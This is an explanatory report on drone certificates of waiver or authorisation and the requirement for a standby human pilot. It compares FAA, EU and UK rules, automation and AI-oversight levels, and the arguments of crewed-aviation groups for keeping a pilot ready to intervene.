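# Drone certificates of authorisation and the standby human pilot: why the pilot is required and what could replace the requirement

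## Certificates of authorisation, remote pilots and the meaning of human-in-command

Many drones can fly a whole mission with nobody steering, but aviation authorities generally allow this only while a human pilot is ready to take control. For example, when a county fire department inspects a levee after heavy rain, a firefighter draws the route on a tablet. The drone takes off, climbs to 200 feet, follows the levee for twenty minutes taking photographs, and lands where it started. A pilot stands nearby with a controller but, on an ordinary day, never uses it. The department trains and pays this pilot because it may not fly the drone without one.

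### What the certificate covers

In the United States, the department's permission may take the form of a Certificate of Waiver or Authorization (COA). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the national aviation regulator, issues COAs through its Air Traffic Organization, which runs air traffic control. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operational Approval* (2013), a notice to inspectors that lapsed in July 2014, describes a COA as approval for a specific operation. Even a COA prepared in advance for disasters specifies the location. FAA staff evaluate and sign everything else beforehand, then add the location and sign again when they know where the disaster is.

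Operators apply online. They describe their planned flights, the area, the aircraft, how they will keep watch on it and the crew's qualifications, according to the FAA's privacy assessment of the application system (2025). Under the 2013 notice, air traffic specialists checked the plan against air traffic control procedures, a safety inspector judged whether the operator had reduced the risks enough, and the certificate included both sets of requirements. The FAA usually answers within 60 days of receiving a complete application, according to its *Certificates of Waiver or Authorization (COA)*.

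Most commercial drone flights in the United States need no COA because they come under Part 107, the standing rule for drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms). It lets a person with a remote pilot certificate fly without asking the FAA about each flight, at least away from airports. A public agency such as the fire department can either use Part 107 or apply for a COA, according to Penn State's drone course page *Certificate of Waiver, Airworthiness Certificates, and Certificate of Authorization (COA)*. Private operators apply for a COA when Part 107 doesn't cover their flights. The FAA application screens list aircraft above the weight limit, missions that would break a rule the agency cannot waive, and aircraft that fly under a special exemption or airworthiness certificate.

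A COA is easy to confuse with two other aviation documents. A pilot certificate, the American term for a pilot's licence, shows that a person has the required knowledge and skill. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an aircraft conforms to its approved design and is in condition for safe operation. A COA allows a specific operator to fly a specific aircraft in specific airspace under set conditions, so a licensed pilot flying a sound drone can still be breaking the law without one. In 2013 the FAA required civil operators who already held a special airworthiness certificate to obtain a COA as well, whereas public agencies could declare their own aircraft airworthy in a signed statement on letterhead.

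The European counterpart is the operational authorisation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) generally lets a drone under 25 kilograms fly in the "open" category, without prior permission, if it stays in the pilot's sight, within 120 metres of the ground and clear of crowds. An operator who wants to exceed those limits enters the "specific" category and submits a risk assessment, and the national authority issues an authorisation if it finds the risks adequately mitigated. Carrying passengers puts a flight in the "certified" category, where the aircraft and the operator need certificates and the remote pilot may need a licence. The United Kingdom kept the scheme when it left the EU, and its Civil Aviation Authority now issues operational authorisations there.

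### The pilot in command

Aviation law gives one person, the pilot in command, final authority over a flight and final responsibility for it. In 2013 the FAA applied the same rule to drones, with the remote pilot in command holding the role from the ground. Other people may handle the controls, but the pilot in command stays responsible. The agency allowed one pilot in command per aircraft and one aircraft per pilot in command, and that person had to be in a position to assume control.

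US rules require pilots to watch for other aircraft and keep clear of them, a duty called see-and-avoid, but a drone has nobody on board to do this. The usual substitute is to keep the drone in visual line of sight, which means the pilot or an observer must see it with the unaided eye (glasses and contact lenses are allowed) well enough to control it, know where it is and scan the air around it. Flight in which the remote pilot cannot see the aircraft this way is called beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). Under the FAA's *Other Information and Best Practices*, a remote pilot who misses a crewed aircraft because something such as a hill or building blocks the view is still responsible for avoiding it.

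In 2013 the FAA knew of no certifiable detect-and-avoid system (sensors and software that find other aircraft and steer clear of them) that could replace those eyes. It now offers public safety agencies a waiver that relies mainly on electronic detection, but according to the FAA's *Public Aircraft Public Safety Operation CoW COA FAQ*, only about 13% of applicants have such equipment. About 87% fit a different version, which has them avoid traffic by flying close to obstacles, where crewed aircraft seldom go. The pilot at the levee thus has two jobs, taking over if the automation fails and watching for other aircraft, and a device that does one may not do the other.

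A remote pilot needs a radio link to take over. In a lost link, the connection breaks and the aircraft carries out a planned, predictable manoeuvre. It might fly to a set point and circle until the connection returns or, if it doesn't return, land itself or end the flight at a place the operator chose beforehand. If the aircraft does something unpredictable instead, the FAA calls the event a fly-away. During a lost link the pilot can do little except watch and tell air traffic control. The 2013 notice allowed drones into shared airspace only if a pilot could intervene directly, but it exempted lost link because the pilot is then technically out of the loop. The FAA therefore accepted periods of flight without pilot control, provided that the operator had planned them and air traffic control knew the plan.

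### Automation and autonomy

The levee drone runs by itself, but regulators define "autonomous" in different ways. In a March 2024 concept paper on AI, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines automation as the use of control systems and information technology to reduce the need for human input, and autonomy as the ability of a system to modify its intended domain of use or its goal without outside intervention. By this test, a drone that follows a route someone drew is only automated. It would be autonomous if it could switch from inspecting levees to inspecting bridges on its own. Under EU drone law, by contrast, the European Commission calls an operation autonomous when the remote pilot is unable to intervene, so a drone flying a fixed route with its receiver switched off would count, however simple its software.

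The FAA now distrusts the phrase "autonomous aircraft". Designers automate individual tasks, so the agency's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) sorts the automation of each task into one of four categories.

| Category | Automation can perform the task | Pilot must monitor it | Pilot can perform the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
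| Alternative | Yes | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes | No | No |

One drone can fall under several of these categories at once. Keeping a four-rotor aircraft level takes motor adjustments many times a second, which no pilot could make by hand, so that task would be autonomous even on a toy drone. Following the levee is supervised, because the pilot has to watch and can take over.

If the pilot were sent away from the mat, route-following could become "alternative" rather than autonomous. In the alternative category, the automation works unsupervised in the conditions it can handle, and a pilot performs the task in the rest. A pilot must therefore be within reach, but need not watch until conditions exceed what the automation can handle. The autonomous category requires much more proof, because the automation has to find and carry out the right behaviour in every possible operating condition.

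### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Debates about AI oversight use another set of labels, which the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI defined in its 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Human-in-the-loop means a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the group thought neither possible nor desirable in many cases. Human-on-the-loop means people can intervene during the system's design cycle and monitor its operation. Human-in-command means a person can oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider social and legal effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it in any situation. It can also include the power to override the system.

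The standby pilot does not fit neatly into any of these categories. The pilot is not in the loop, because nobody at the levee approves each course correction. "On the loop" is closer, but the group's wording limits human intervention to the design cycle and allows only monitoring during the flight, whereas a standby pilot can take over the controls mid-flight. Under these definitions, the person in command is whoever decides that the drone flies today, perhaps the fire chief.

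EASA's 2024 paper responds to the expert group's later assessment list item by item. Asked which of the three labels applies, the agency replies that it does not use these mechanisms and saw no need to define others. An applicant who wants to use the terms has to define them. The agency was also unenthusiastic about the list's "stop button" and prefers to speak of safely overriding an operation, which makes sense for aircraft because a drone that stops its motors falls.

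EASA uses levels instead of these labels, based on how much authority the system holds. At Level 1, the AI helps a person who makes every decision. At Level 2, it can select and carry out actions, but a person oversees it fully, can override it at any time and remains accountable. At Level 3, it has full authority, with a person monitoring from a distance (3A) or no end user involved (3B). The 2024 guidance applies only to machine learning, so a levee drone that flies a fixed route on conventional software is subject only to the drone regulation.

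Rules for the lower levels are further along than rules for Level 3. In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The trade outlet Unmanned Airspace reported that the proposal prepares the industry for Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026 EASA opened for comment a new issue of the concept paper with Level 3 guidance, covering operations in which the end user is "either remotely present, or not present" (EASA, 2026). *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary by mefby, describes two forms of oversight in the new issue, one by a remote person who steps in only on an alert and the other by an independent system that replaces the watching human.

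In Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, Guillaume Soudain, who leads EASA's work on AI, said of the levels in the agency's first concept paper that "None of these cases will fully escape human oversight". He reasoned that people must fully oversee the design phase even where nobody can override the system in flight. Oversight of the design does not settle who is accountable for a particular flight. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) still listed that among the questions for regulators to ask applicants.

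### Responsibility, intervention and readiness

The question is hard to answer because "a human in charge" can mean a person who is accountable for the flight, a technical means of intervening in it, or a person who is watching and ready to intervene. In practice, a flight can have some of these without the others.

A COA names a "Responsible Person" for the overall safety of the operation. Commercial UAV News, a trade publication, notes that this person may not be the pilot, or even work for the same company. For example, a customer may obtain the COA and hire a national contractor, which then hires a local pilot. The person who must ensure that everyone follows the COA's conditions can be two contracts away from the person flying, which the publication considers dangerous. The FAA also holds the manufacturer responsible for a system that performs its intended function, the pilot for conducting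 the flight safely in the conditions of the day, and a certificated operator for supporting the pilot.

The pilot's means of intervening can be much simpler than control sticks. It can be a button that orders the drone home, or a flight termination system that ends the flight on the pilot's command. In 2013, the FAA could require a termination system for drones without redundant systems. If the link to the drone is lost, the pilot may be unable to control it but is still responsible for the flight.

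Readiness depends on the pilot's position and attention. A pilot answering e-mail beside the mat has the responsibility and the controller but is not ready. EASA addressed this sort of gap in 2026 when it wrote that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asked for a workable role with training, alerts and a way to recover.

A standby pilot is responsible for the flight, has the means to intervene and is ready to use them. Human-in-command requires only that someone answers for the flight and has some way to stop it. Read literally, the expert group's definition may require even less, because it mentions an override only as something command can include. A fire chief who decided each morning whether to fly might satisfy it. That is too little for an aircraft, because wind or an approaching helicopter can make a sound decision unsafe ten minutes after take-off. Command over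 a flight therefore has to include a way to end it safely while the drone is in the air.

Given that, the chief could sit at the station, set the maximum wind speed for flights, and order the drone to land when an alert comes in, with nobody standing by the mat. The chief might even cover six levees at once, which the limit of one aircraft per pilot prevented in 2013. Part 108, a proposed US rule for routine BVLOS flight, would move in this direction by replacing the individual remote pilot with an accountable operator and supervising staff.

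The department would give up readiness. The FAA credits pilots with managing situations that neither the designer nor the operator foresaw, and warns that this becomes difficult or impossible once their tasks become autonomous. A chief who relies on alerts has less time to understand a problem than a pilot who has been watching all along, and may never learn of a problem that nobody thought to build an alert for.

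## What the certificates require of the pilot

The FAA's requirements for the pilot determine whether the fire chief could run the levee flights on alerts, with nobody at the mat. The pilot's duty to stand by comes from several clauses read together. The phrase "backup remote pilot" does not appear in the agency's 2013 notice to inspectors or in the certificate it gave the University of Alaska Fairbanks in 2016. The FAA has since relaxed its rules on where the pilot may be, who watches the sky and how many drones one pilot may handle, but it still expects somebody to be able to change what the drone is doing.

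### The 2013 notice

In paragraph 14.k, "Autonomous Operations", the FAA observed that most drones are autonomous to some degree, and it allowed only those with "the capability of direct pilot intervention" into shared airspace. The limit did not apply in active restricted or warning areas or, with approval, in prohibited areas. In these areas, the government keeps ordinary traffic out or warns it of hazards such as gunnery. Taken alone, the limit is a condition on the aircraft, so a drone that accepts commands would meet it even with no pilot on duty.

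In paragraph 16, the FAA required every flight to have a designated pilot in command at all times, in a position to assume control. That pilot had to be able to take over at any point from whoever was handling the controls, whether an internal pilot, who flies from the instruments in the control station, or an external pilot, who flies by watching the aircraft. If anything made the flight unsafe, the pilot in command had to land as soon as safely practical. The paragraph did not require the pilot in command to steer during normal flight.

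Other clauses kept the pilot's attention on one flight. Pilots could not perform crew duties for a second drone or also serve as the observer who watches for other aircraft. The pilot in command had to ensure that crew members performed only the duties required for safe flight. The FAA applied the airlines' sterile cockpit rule, which bars all unrelated activity, during take-off, landing and any other phase in which a distraction could compromise safety.

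Together these clauses describe a standby pilot. The aircraft must accept an intervention, a named person must be in position to make one, and that person may not look after any other aircraft. The limit on crew duties prevents the chief from standing by for six levees at once, and the clause on position prevents the pilot from being absent during the flight. The FAA did not argue for requiring such a person. Its policy treated a drone as an aircraft flown by a pilot, wherever the pilot sits, and the notice set out what that pilot must be able to do.

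The word "direct" is less clear. The FAA put "direct pilot intervention" in brackets after "completely manual", which suggests that the pilot must be able to steer with control sticks. On that reading, a drone that accepts only a new waypoint or a command to return home would not meet the requirement. A US Navy manual states the same rule more loosely. In *System Considerations*, the Navy requires "the capability of pilot intervention, or pilot-on-the-loop", which sounds more like supervision than steering.

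### What the lost-link exemption concedes

A pilot cannot intervene while the radio link is down. Because any link can fail, a strict version of paragraph 14.k would have grounded every drone. The FAA exempted aircraft "operating under lost link" and focused on making their behaviour predictable.

The agency worked out the lost-link procedure with the local air traffic facility and wrote it into the certificate. The procedure covered the route, the transponder (the device that identifies an aircraft to radar), the points where the drone would circle and the places where it could end the flight. A drone under an air traffic clearance had to keep to that clearance long enough for controllers to move other traffic out of its way. The procedure had to avoid unexpected turns and changes of altitude, and generally had to keep the drone over water or thinly populated land. If the link stayed down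 beyond a set time, the drone could also try another circling point or, in some cases, circle until it ran out of fuel.

This concession weakens any claim that flight without a pilot's control is unacceptable in principle. An applicant who wants to operate without a standby pilot can reasonably point out that the drone is already able to finish a flight alone, and that the FAA has reviewed how it does so.

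The exemption doesn't help the applicant much, because it covers a failure that the FAA expects to be uncommon and short. Suppose a drone makes 100 twenty-minute flights and loses its link once, for four minutes. It has flown without a pilot's control for 4 of 2,000 minutes, or 0.2% of the time. If the department removed the pilot from all 100 flights, exposure to whatever the pilot would have prevented would rise 500-fold. A risk that is tolerable for four minutes may not be tolerable at that scale. A drone circling on a lost link is also no better at detecting a helicopter than it was before.

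The FAA's other rules fit this narrower reading. The agency could suspend or cancel a certificate over intermittent or persistent lost links. A department that deliberately switched off its receiver could not plausibly call the result a lost link. Under paragraph 14.k, its drone would also no longer qualify for shared airspace.

### A certificate from 2016

The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver or Authorization* (2016) for the University of Alaska Fairbanks, number 2015-WSA-41, shows how these rules applied to an actual crew. It allowed the university's drone test site to fly the Arcturus T-20, a fixed-wing drone, over northern Oregon for aeronautical research from July 2016 to July 2018, at up to 9,999 feet above sea level. The certificate took effect two years after the notice lapsed, and its standard conditions are on a form dated June 2012, a year before the notice. The FAA was apparently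 attaching these conditions to certificates before it issued the notice, and it continued to do so after the notice expired.

Unless a special provision allowed otherwise, the university could fly only one drone at a time in any operating area, from one control station and with one pilot. Visual observers had to watch at all times, except in the highest airspace and in restricted and warning areas. They could watch from the ground or from a chase plane, a crewed aircraft flying nearby. Without a chase plane, the drone had to stay within 1.5 nautical miles horizontally and 4,000 feet vertically, the limits the university had set for its own surveillance. The FAA did not let equipment replace the observers, and it prohibited the crew from using a traffic collision avoidance system, which warns airline pilots of nearby aircraft.

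Clause F.7 comes closest to a standby duty. Under it, the pilot in command or a supplemental pilot has the ability to take over as internal or external pilot "at any point during the flight". The clause is loosely drafted and lacks the word "must", so a reader could take it as permission for pilots to change seats. Clause D.1 is firmer, requiring the pilot to stay in two-way contact with air traffic control and be able to manoeuvre the drone when instructed, for example by turning left to make room for an air ambulance.

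Even D.1 allowed exceptions through special provisions, and the university had one. When it flew without a chase plane, telephone coordination before the flight and other special provisions replaced continuous contact with controllers. The FAA was evidently willing to adjust parts of the pilot's role for a particular place and operation, although it wrote that the certificate would set no precedent.

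The certificate also barred the pilot from any activity not directly related to operating the aircraft, including while waiting. The FAA gave operating sensors and other payloads as an example of a prohibited activity. Under these terms, the pilot at the levee could not work the camera or answer e-mail. The restriction appears under the sterile-cockpit heading but, unlike the clauses around it, is not limited to critical phases of flight.

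In case the drone lost its control link, the university had to submit at least one point where it would "autonomously hold, or loiter", in the FAA's words, one alternative landing site and one flight termination point, or an acceptable substitute. Flight termination means deliberately flying the aircraft into the ground. The drone had to be able to glide to a termination point with its engine off from anywhere on its route. Away from the drone's home airport, termination points had to be at least five nautical miles from airports, populated areas and major roads. The university had to survey each point before using it and review it at least every six months.

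The university also had to report the number and length of its lost links every month. If the drone carried out its lost-link procedure, the university had to notify the FAA before flying again under the certificate. The FAA permitted flight without pilot control but counted each occurrence as an incident.

### Where the rule went after 2014

The FAA had planned to move the notice's contents into Order 8900.1, its handbook for safety inspectors, before the notice expired. By September 2017 it was referring inspectors to that handbook for general drone operating policy, lost-link planning and crew requirements. Another FAA order, *Airworthiness Certification of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2017), also contains the rule on automation, and the agency still listed it as active in 2026. That order covers drones with experimental certificates and special flight permits,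 so it does not directly govern a fire department that declares its own aircraft airworthy.

In the 2017 version, the FAA first states the purpose, which is that a drone must be able to avoid hazards in time, for example by changing speed, altitude, heading or route. It then prohibits a drone from flying a preprogrammed profile in shared airspace if the pilot cannot change these after launch. The FAA again exempts lost link, in nearly the same words as in 2013.

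This mostly settles what "direct" means. A pilot who types in a new altitude has changed the altitude, so the drone needs no control sticks. Read literally, the prohibition might not cover a drone that plans its own way around a helicopter, because such a drone can avoid hazards in time and is arguably not flying a preprogrammed profile. The FAA probably had only fixed routes in mind, and the separate requirement for a pilot in command would apply anyway.

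The rules for air traffic staff have changed more. The FAA's *Section 5. 14 CFR Part 91, UAS Operations* limits pilots and observers to responsibility for one drone at a time "unless authorized in the COA". Part 91 is the general set of flight rules that COA holders fly under. The certificate must still include lost-link procedures, where controllers can look up what the drone will do if the control link fails.

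The Alaska certificate waived no regulations, and the FAA expected the crew to comply with see-and-avoid through its observers. Under *Processing of 14 CFR § 91.113(b) Waiver Requests* (2026), a notice in force since June 2026, the FAA holds that no drone can meet the see-and-avoid rule as written, because nobody is on board. Every Part 91 drone flight therefore needs a waiver or an exemption from the rule. The agency also no longer requires a separate observer for many simple flights, and the levee flight would qualify. A drone generally needs no separate observer if it weighs under 55 pounds, stays within the operator's sight, flies no faster than 100 miles per hour and keeps below 400 feet (or a lower limit near airports).

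The same notice allows one pilot to fly several drones from a single control station under a COA. The drones must stay within sight of the pilot or of observers in immediate voice contact, and a geofence (a software boundary that the drone will not cross) must keep them inside a defined volume. If one drone fails, it must not endanger the others. The FAA also requires the pilot to maintain "precise control" of every aircraft. Nobody can manually fly thirty drones at once, so "precise control" has to mean giving commands through software that the pilot can trust to carry them out. The chief could therefore be the pilot for several drones at one levee, but not for drones at six levees out of sight of each other.

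### Police and fire drones

Many police departments now keep drones in weatherproof docks on rooftops and launch them when an emergency call comes in, a practice called drone as first responder. The drone often arrives before the officers, and its pilot may be miles away. The FAA's *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization (CoW/A)* (2025), a set of answers to common questions, covers the fast-track waiver that most of these programmes use. The FAA's public list of these waivers has 1,600 entries, including some for small-town fire departments, county sheriffs and California's state fire service.

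The waiver lasts 48 months and combines several older kinds of public-safety COA, which remain valid until they expire but cannot be renewed. It lets a department fly beyond visual line of sight without observers, although the FAA encourages their use. The waiver sets no fixed limit on how far the drone may go from its pilot, but it requires the drone to carry a light visible for three statute miles and the pilot to monitor a receiver for position signals that crewed aircraft broadcast. The drone must either stay low and near obstacles or rely on approved detection equipment. Flights above the standard altitudes need a separate COA, such as the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver or Authorization* for the police department in Chula Vista, California.

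A pilot may fly from a command post if the department can explain how the pilot will detect and avoid other aircraft from there. Skydio's *Obtain a Public Safety Part 91 BVLOS Certificate of Waiver* (2025), a guide from an American drone manufacturer, describes three arrangements:

- The pilot sets the drone down, inspects it and launches it on the spot.
- A patrol officer sets it down, and a distant pilot connects over the mobile phone network.
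- The drone waits in a dock, and a pilot who may be elsewhere checks it electronically before take-off.

The FAA based the waiver on one pilot for each drone and considers requests for one pilot to operate several drones case by case. Its answers contain nothing as explicit as the 2013 sentence on direct intervention, but the duty to take over follows from rules that the waiver leaves in place. The pilot must still avoid other aircraft at any distance and must not create a collision hazard. If the drone cannot avoid traffic on its own, the pilot must be able to redirect it to meet these duties. *Streamlined FAA 91.113 Waiver for Public Safety UAS Operations*, from the Chinese drone manufacturer DJI, lists among the conditions a pre-programmed return home and a duty to call air traffic control if the drone flies away.

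The county fire department therefore no longer needs the mat. Its pilot could sit in the station, but the department would still need one pilot for each drone in the air.

### Part 107

Part 107, the standing rule for small drones, sets a similar requirement in different words. Under the FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), the remote pilot in command must be able to direct the aircraft so that it complies with the rules. According to a report from the National Academies, which advises the US government on science, this applies even to an entirely preprogrammed flight, because the pilot is responsible for avoiding collisions and giving way and must be able to take direct command of the drone to do either.

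Part 107 is stricter about inexperienced people than about software. Someone without a remote pilot certificate may handle the controls only under the direct supervision of a remote pilot who can immediately take direct control. When an autopilot is flying, the remote pilot needs only a general ability to direct the aircraft, and being able to command it to climb, change route or land can be enough. The FAA has not explained the difference this way, but it makes some sense because a novice can fly into a tree in two seconds, whereas an autopilot on a surveyed route seldom does anything so sudden.

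The FAA can waive some parts of the rule, including the requirement to keep the drone in sight and the limit of one drone per pilot. Its list of waivable sections does not include the requirement that the pilot be able to direct the aircraft. An operator seeking relief from that requirement would need a formal exemption, or possibly a waiver under section 927 of a 2024 law, which lets the agency approve certain drone operations outside the limits of a regulation.

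The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) for St Joseph's Health, a hospital in Paterson, New Jersey, is an ordinary waiver, yet it allows one remote pilot to fly up to four docked drones at once, out of sight, from anywhere in the continental United States. The drones automatically follow routes that the operator plans in advance, and the pilot may fly manually "as necessary". The waiver took effect in June 2026 and runs for four years.

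The conditions require checks and equipment that replace much of what a pilot on site would notice. Before operations begin, the pilot must check that the radio signal is strong enough to control the drone along the entire route. The control station must sound or display an alert when a drone's performance degrades, it leaves its boundary, the link drops or an intruder appears. Each drone must carry an independent flight termination system that can bring it down safely inside the operating area if the control system fails. If the link drops, the drone first follows a set route to regain it, then carries out the procedure in the hospital's application.

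The FAA is stricter when the pilot uses a hand-held controller instead of the remote system. The pilot must then be inside the operating area, have a continuous view of the airspace for two statute miles around the drone, and fly only one drone.

This is close to the arrangement in which the chief sits at the station and waits for alerts. The main difference is that the person waiting is a certificated remote pilot who can redirect any of the four drones. Evidence beyond the wording of a waiver is needed to establish whether one person can do that well when two drones need help at once.

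### Europe and the United Kingdom

European law is clearer about both the standby pilot and the alternative. The EU's 2018 basic aviation regulation defines a remote pilot as the person responsible for safely conducting the flight, either by working the controls or, when the drone flies automatically, by monitoring its course and "remaining able to intervene and change the course at any time". This definition covers most of what the FAA spread over several clauses.

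EASA's guidance on the 2019 drone regulation distinguishes autonomous operations, in which the remote pilot cannot intervene, from automatic flight, in which the drone follows programmed instructions but the pilot can still intervene. Under the guidance, an operation does not become autonomous when the pilot cannot intervene because the link has failed or an emergency procedure is under way. The effect is similar to that of the American exemption, but Europe achieves it through how it defines autonomy, so a drone that loses its link is still part of a piloted operation.

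Whether autonomous operation is legal depends on the category. In the open category, which needs no prior permission, the remote pilot must be able to maintain control of the drone except when the link is lost or the drone is a free-flight model. A European fire department could fly the levee route this way, with the pilot at the mat. In the specific category, the operator must designate a remote pilot for each flight or, for an autonomous operation, allocate the pilot's responsibilities and tasks during every phase of the flight.

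European law therefore provides for a flight that no remote pilot can interrupt. The FAA's 2013 notice allowed this in shared airspace only during a lost link. Such a flight in Europe still needs the national authority's approval, and the authority must find the risk assessment convincing. The operator must also show who or what will check the weather, keep the drone away from crewed aircraft and respond when things go wrong.

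The same definitions and categories apply in the United Kingdom. The Civil Aviation Authority decides specific-category applications one by one, and since April 2025 applicants have generally used a British version of the international method for assessing drone risk. A British operator who wants to fly without a pilot able to intervene can therefore apply under an existing legal category, but has to persuade the regulator to authorise that particular operation.

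### Who must be able to do what

| Regime | Who stands ready | What that person must be able to do | Flight with nobody able to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA notice, 2013 | One pilot in command per drone, in a position to assume control | Intervene directly and take over from whoever is flying | During lost link, on a planned procedure |
| University of Alaska certificate, 2016–2018 | One pilot per drone, with observers | Manoeuvre when air traffic control asks and take over at any point | During lost link, with termination points chosen in advance |
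| FAA order on experimental drones, 2017 | The pilot | Change speed, altitude, heading or route | During lost link |
| COA for several drones in sight, 2026 | One pilot for the group | Keep precise control of every drone | Any automatic return must stay inside the set volume |
| Police and fire waiver, 2025 | One remote pilot per drone, possibly at a command post | Avoid other aircraft at any distance | Pre-programmed return home |
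| Part 107 without a waiver | One remote pilot in command per drone, with the drone in sight | Direct the drone so that it complies with the rules | After loss of control, if it poses no undue hazard |
| St Joseph's Health waiver, 2026 | One remote pilot for up to four drones, anywhere in the continental US | Monitor and control every drone, manually if necessary | During lost link, on a set route and then a set procedure |
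| EU and UK, open category | A remote pilot | Maintain control of the drone | During lost link, or with a free-flight model |
| EU and UK, specific category, piloted | A remote pilot | Change the drone's course at any time | During lost link or an emergency procedure |
| EU and UK, specific category, autonomous | Whoever the operator assigns to the pilot's tasks | Carry out those tasks, without having to be able to steer | Throughout the flight, if the authority approves |

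## The case for keeping a pilot ready to take over

Most of the arguments for a standby pilot come from people who share the air with drones, and were made in response to the FAA's moves to loosen its rules. In 2022, an FAA advisory committee recommended rules for routine flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), and in August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108. According to the legal news site JD Supra, 64 of the committee's 86 members supported its report. Ten voted against it, including the groups for airline pilots, private aircraft owners and helicopter operators.

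The dissenters share the principle that newcomers should not pass their safety burden to people who are already flying. Their filings and the FAA's practice provide four arguments for keeping a pilot.

### The pilot stands in for evidence about the aircraft

The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, contrasts drones with other civil aircraft in its white paper *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (2015). Designers of crewed aircraft analyse failures singly and in combination. They generally must not let any single failure kill someone, and they give critical systems several backups. In 2015 no such standards existed for drones, so regulators could judge a design only case by case. A fire department can still declare its own drone airworthy.

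A regulator that does not know how often a drone's autopilot fails cannot estimate the risk of letting it fly without a standby pilot. But it knows what a certificated pilot has studied and which tests the pilot has passed. Requiring a pilot gives some protection against unmeasured failures, because the pilot can steer the drone away from people and land it. ALPA reasoned similarly when it complained that no rule required technology to stop a drone from flying too high or too fast. It acknowledged that many crewed aircraft also lack such technology, but it counted their pilots' training, testing and licensing as "a significant mitigation".

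The unions think Part 108 would weaken both the human and the technical safeguards. Under the proposal, the people supervising flights would not need FAA pilot certificates. In *FAA Must Prioritize Safety* (2025), the Transportation Trades Department, a coalition of 39 unions, urges the agency to certify them. It also asks the FAA to test collision-avoidance equipment itself, instead of letting manufacturers or operators "self-declare" that it works. The coalition endorsed ALPA's comments on the rule and reports that ALPA wants the FAA to vet each aircraft's technical capabilities.

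The argument depends on the pilot being able to correct the failures that testing would have found. A pilot can correct a drifting compass or a badly drawn route, but not a dead battery. A drone that loses power at 200 feet hits the ground in about three and a half seconds, which leaves the pilot little time to do anything except warn people nearby. The pilot's commands also pass through the flight computer, so a pilot can't help if the computer has frozen. A pilot can therefore make up for missing evidence about navigation, but hardly at all for missing evidence about motors, batteries and flight computers.

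The argument also weakens as evidence that drones are safe accumulates. ALPA accepts this in principle, since it cites the jet engine and GPS as technologies that were accepted after evaluation and asks for "a proven safety case" before drones are accepted too.

### Some aircraft can be found only by looking

Many crewed aircraft carry ADS-B Out, a transmitter that broadcasts their position, and a drone with a receiver can steer clear of them. However, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA, 2025) told the FAA that at least 17,000 crewed aircraft in the United States have no electrical system to power a transmitter. Aircraft don't need ADS-B in most of the low airspace away from big airports. Transmitters also fail, and hills and buildings can block their signals near the ground.

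VAI's *Part 108*, from the helicopter trade group Vertical Aviation International, reports that a small sample of its utility operators flew more than 40,000 hours a year within 400 feet of structures, over 25,000 of them within 50 feet. These figures count against the reply, sometimes made by drone advocates, that few crewed aircraft fly that low. This matters for the levee drone, because most public safety agencies avoid traffic by staying close to obstacles. Crop-spraying aircraft work at these heights too. NAAA's *Comments on the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) come from an agricultural aviation group that represents 1,560 operators of crewed aircraft and 1,082 drone operators, so it is not simply a lobby against drones.

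Drone operators can't rely on the pilot of a crewed aircraft to see the drone either. In *Cleared to Land* (2019), Wallace, Vance, Loffi and colleagues had ten pilots fly landing approaches in a small Cessna while a quadcopter moved or hovered near their path. The pilots knew it was there, yet they spotted it in only 12 of 40 passes. They saw it in half of the passes when it was moving, but in only 3 of 22 when it was hovering. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) attached the experiment to its dissent in the FAA's *Statement of Concurrence / Non-Concurrence* (2022), the collected ballots of the advisory committee.

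When the pilots saw a moving drone, it was 1,593 feet away on average. At a slow approach speed, that left them about 14.5 seconds, two more than the FAA's recommended minimum for taking evasive action. A pilot who wasn't expecting a drone would presumably do worse. Even a small drone could cause a serious collision. In a University of Dayton test, a 2.1-pound quadcopter fired at a light aircraft's wing damaged the main spar.

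Suppose a crop duster without a transmitter approaches the levee. The drone's receiver won't detect it, and the crop duster's pilot probably won't see a hovering drone in time. The firefighter at the mat can hear the engine, look up and land the drone.

That assumes the firefighter can judge where the crop duster is going, which is harder than it seems. In photographs that Wallace's team took from the ground, the Cessna looked much closer to the drone than it was. A pilot who makes this mistake lands unnecessarily, which is harmless, but poor depth judgement could also cause a pilot to miss a real conflict. AOPA says it knows of numerous cases in which drones came within feet of crewed aircraft, some while ground observers were watching. It cites these cases as a reason to demand more of drones, but they are also evidence against relying on observers.

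### The dispute over right of way

Part 108 has turned this problem into a dispute over who must give way. US rules have long favoured the less manoeuvrable aircraft, so a balloon has priority over an aeroplane. In January 2026 the FAA reopened comments on its plan to give Part 108 drones presumptive right of way over crewed aircraft. Drones would still have to give way to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position, are taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, or are flying in the controlled airspace around busier airports or over the most densely populated areas. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the original proposal discussed right of way.

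The FAA proposed requiring drones to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in certain controlled airspace and over certain populated areas. Elsewhere, a drone could rely on broadcasts, and a crop duster without a transmitter would have to avoid the drone. The plan therefore doesn't show that software can take over the drone pilot's duty to look out. It shifts part of that duty to the pilot of the other aircraft, who, as the evidence in *Cleared to Land* suggests, often can't see the drone. AOPA suspects that the FAA limited the requirement to spare drone operators the cost of better sensors.

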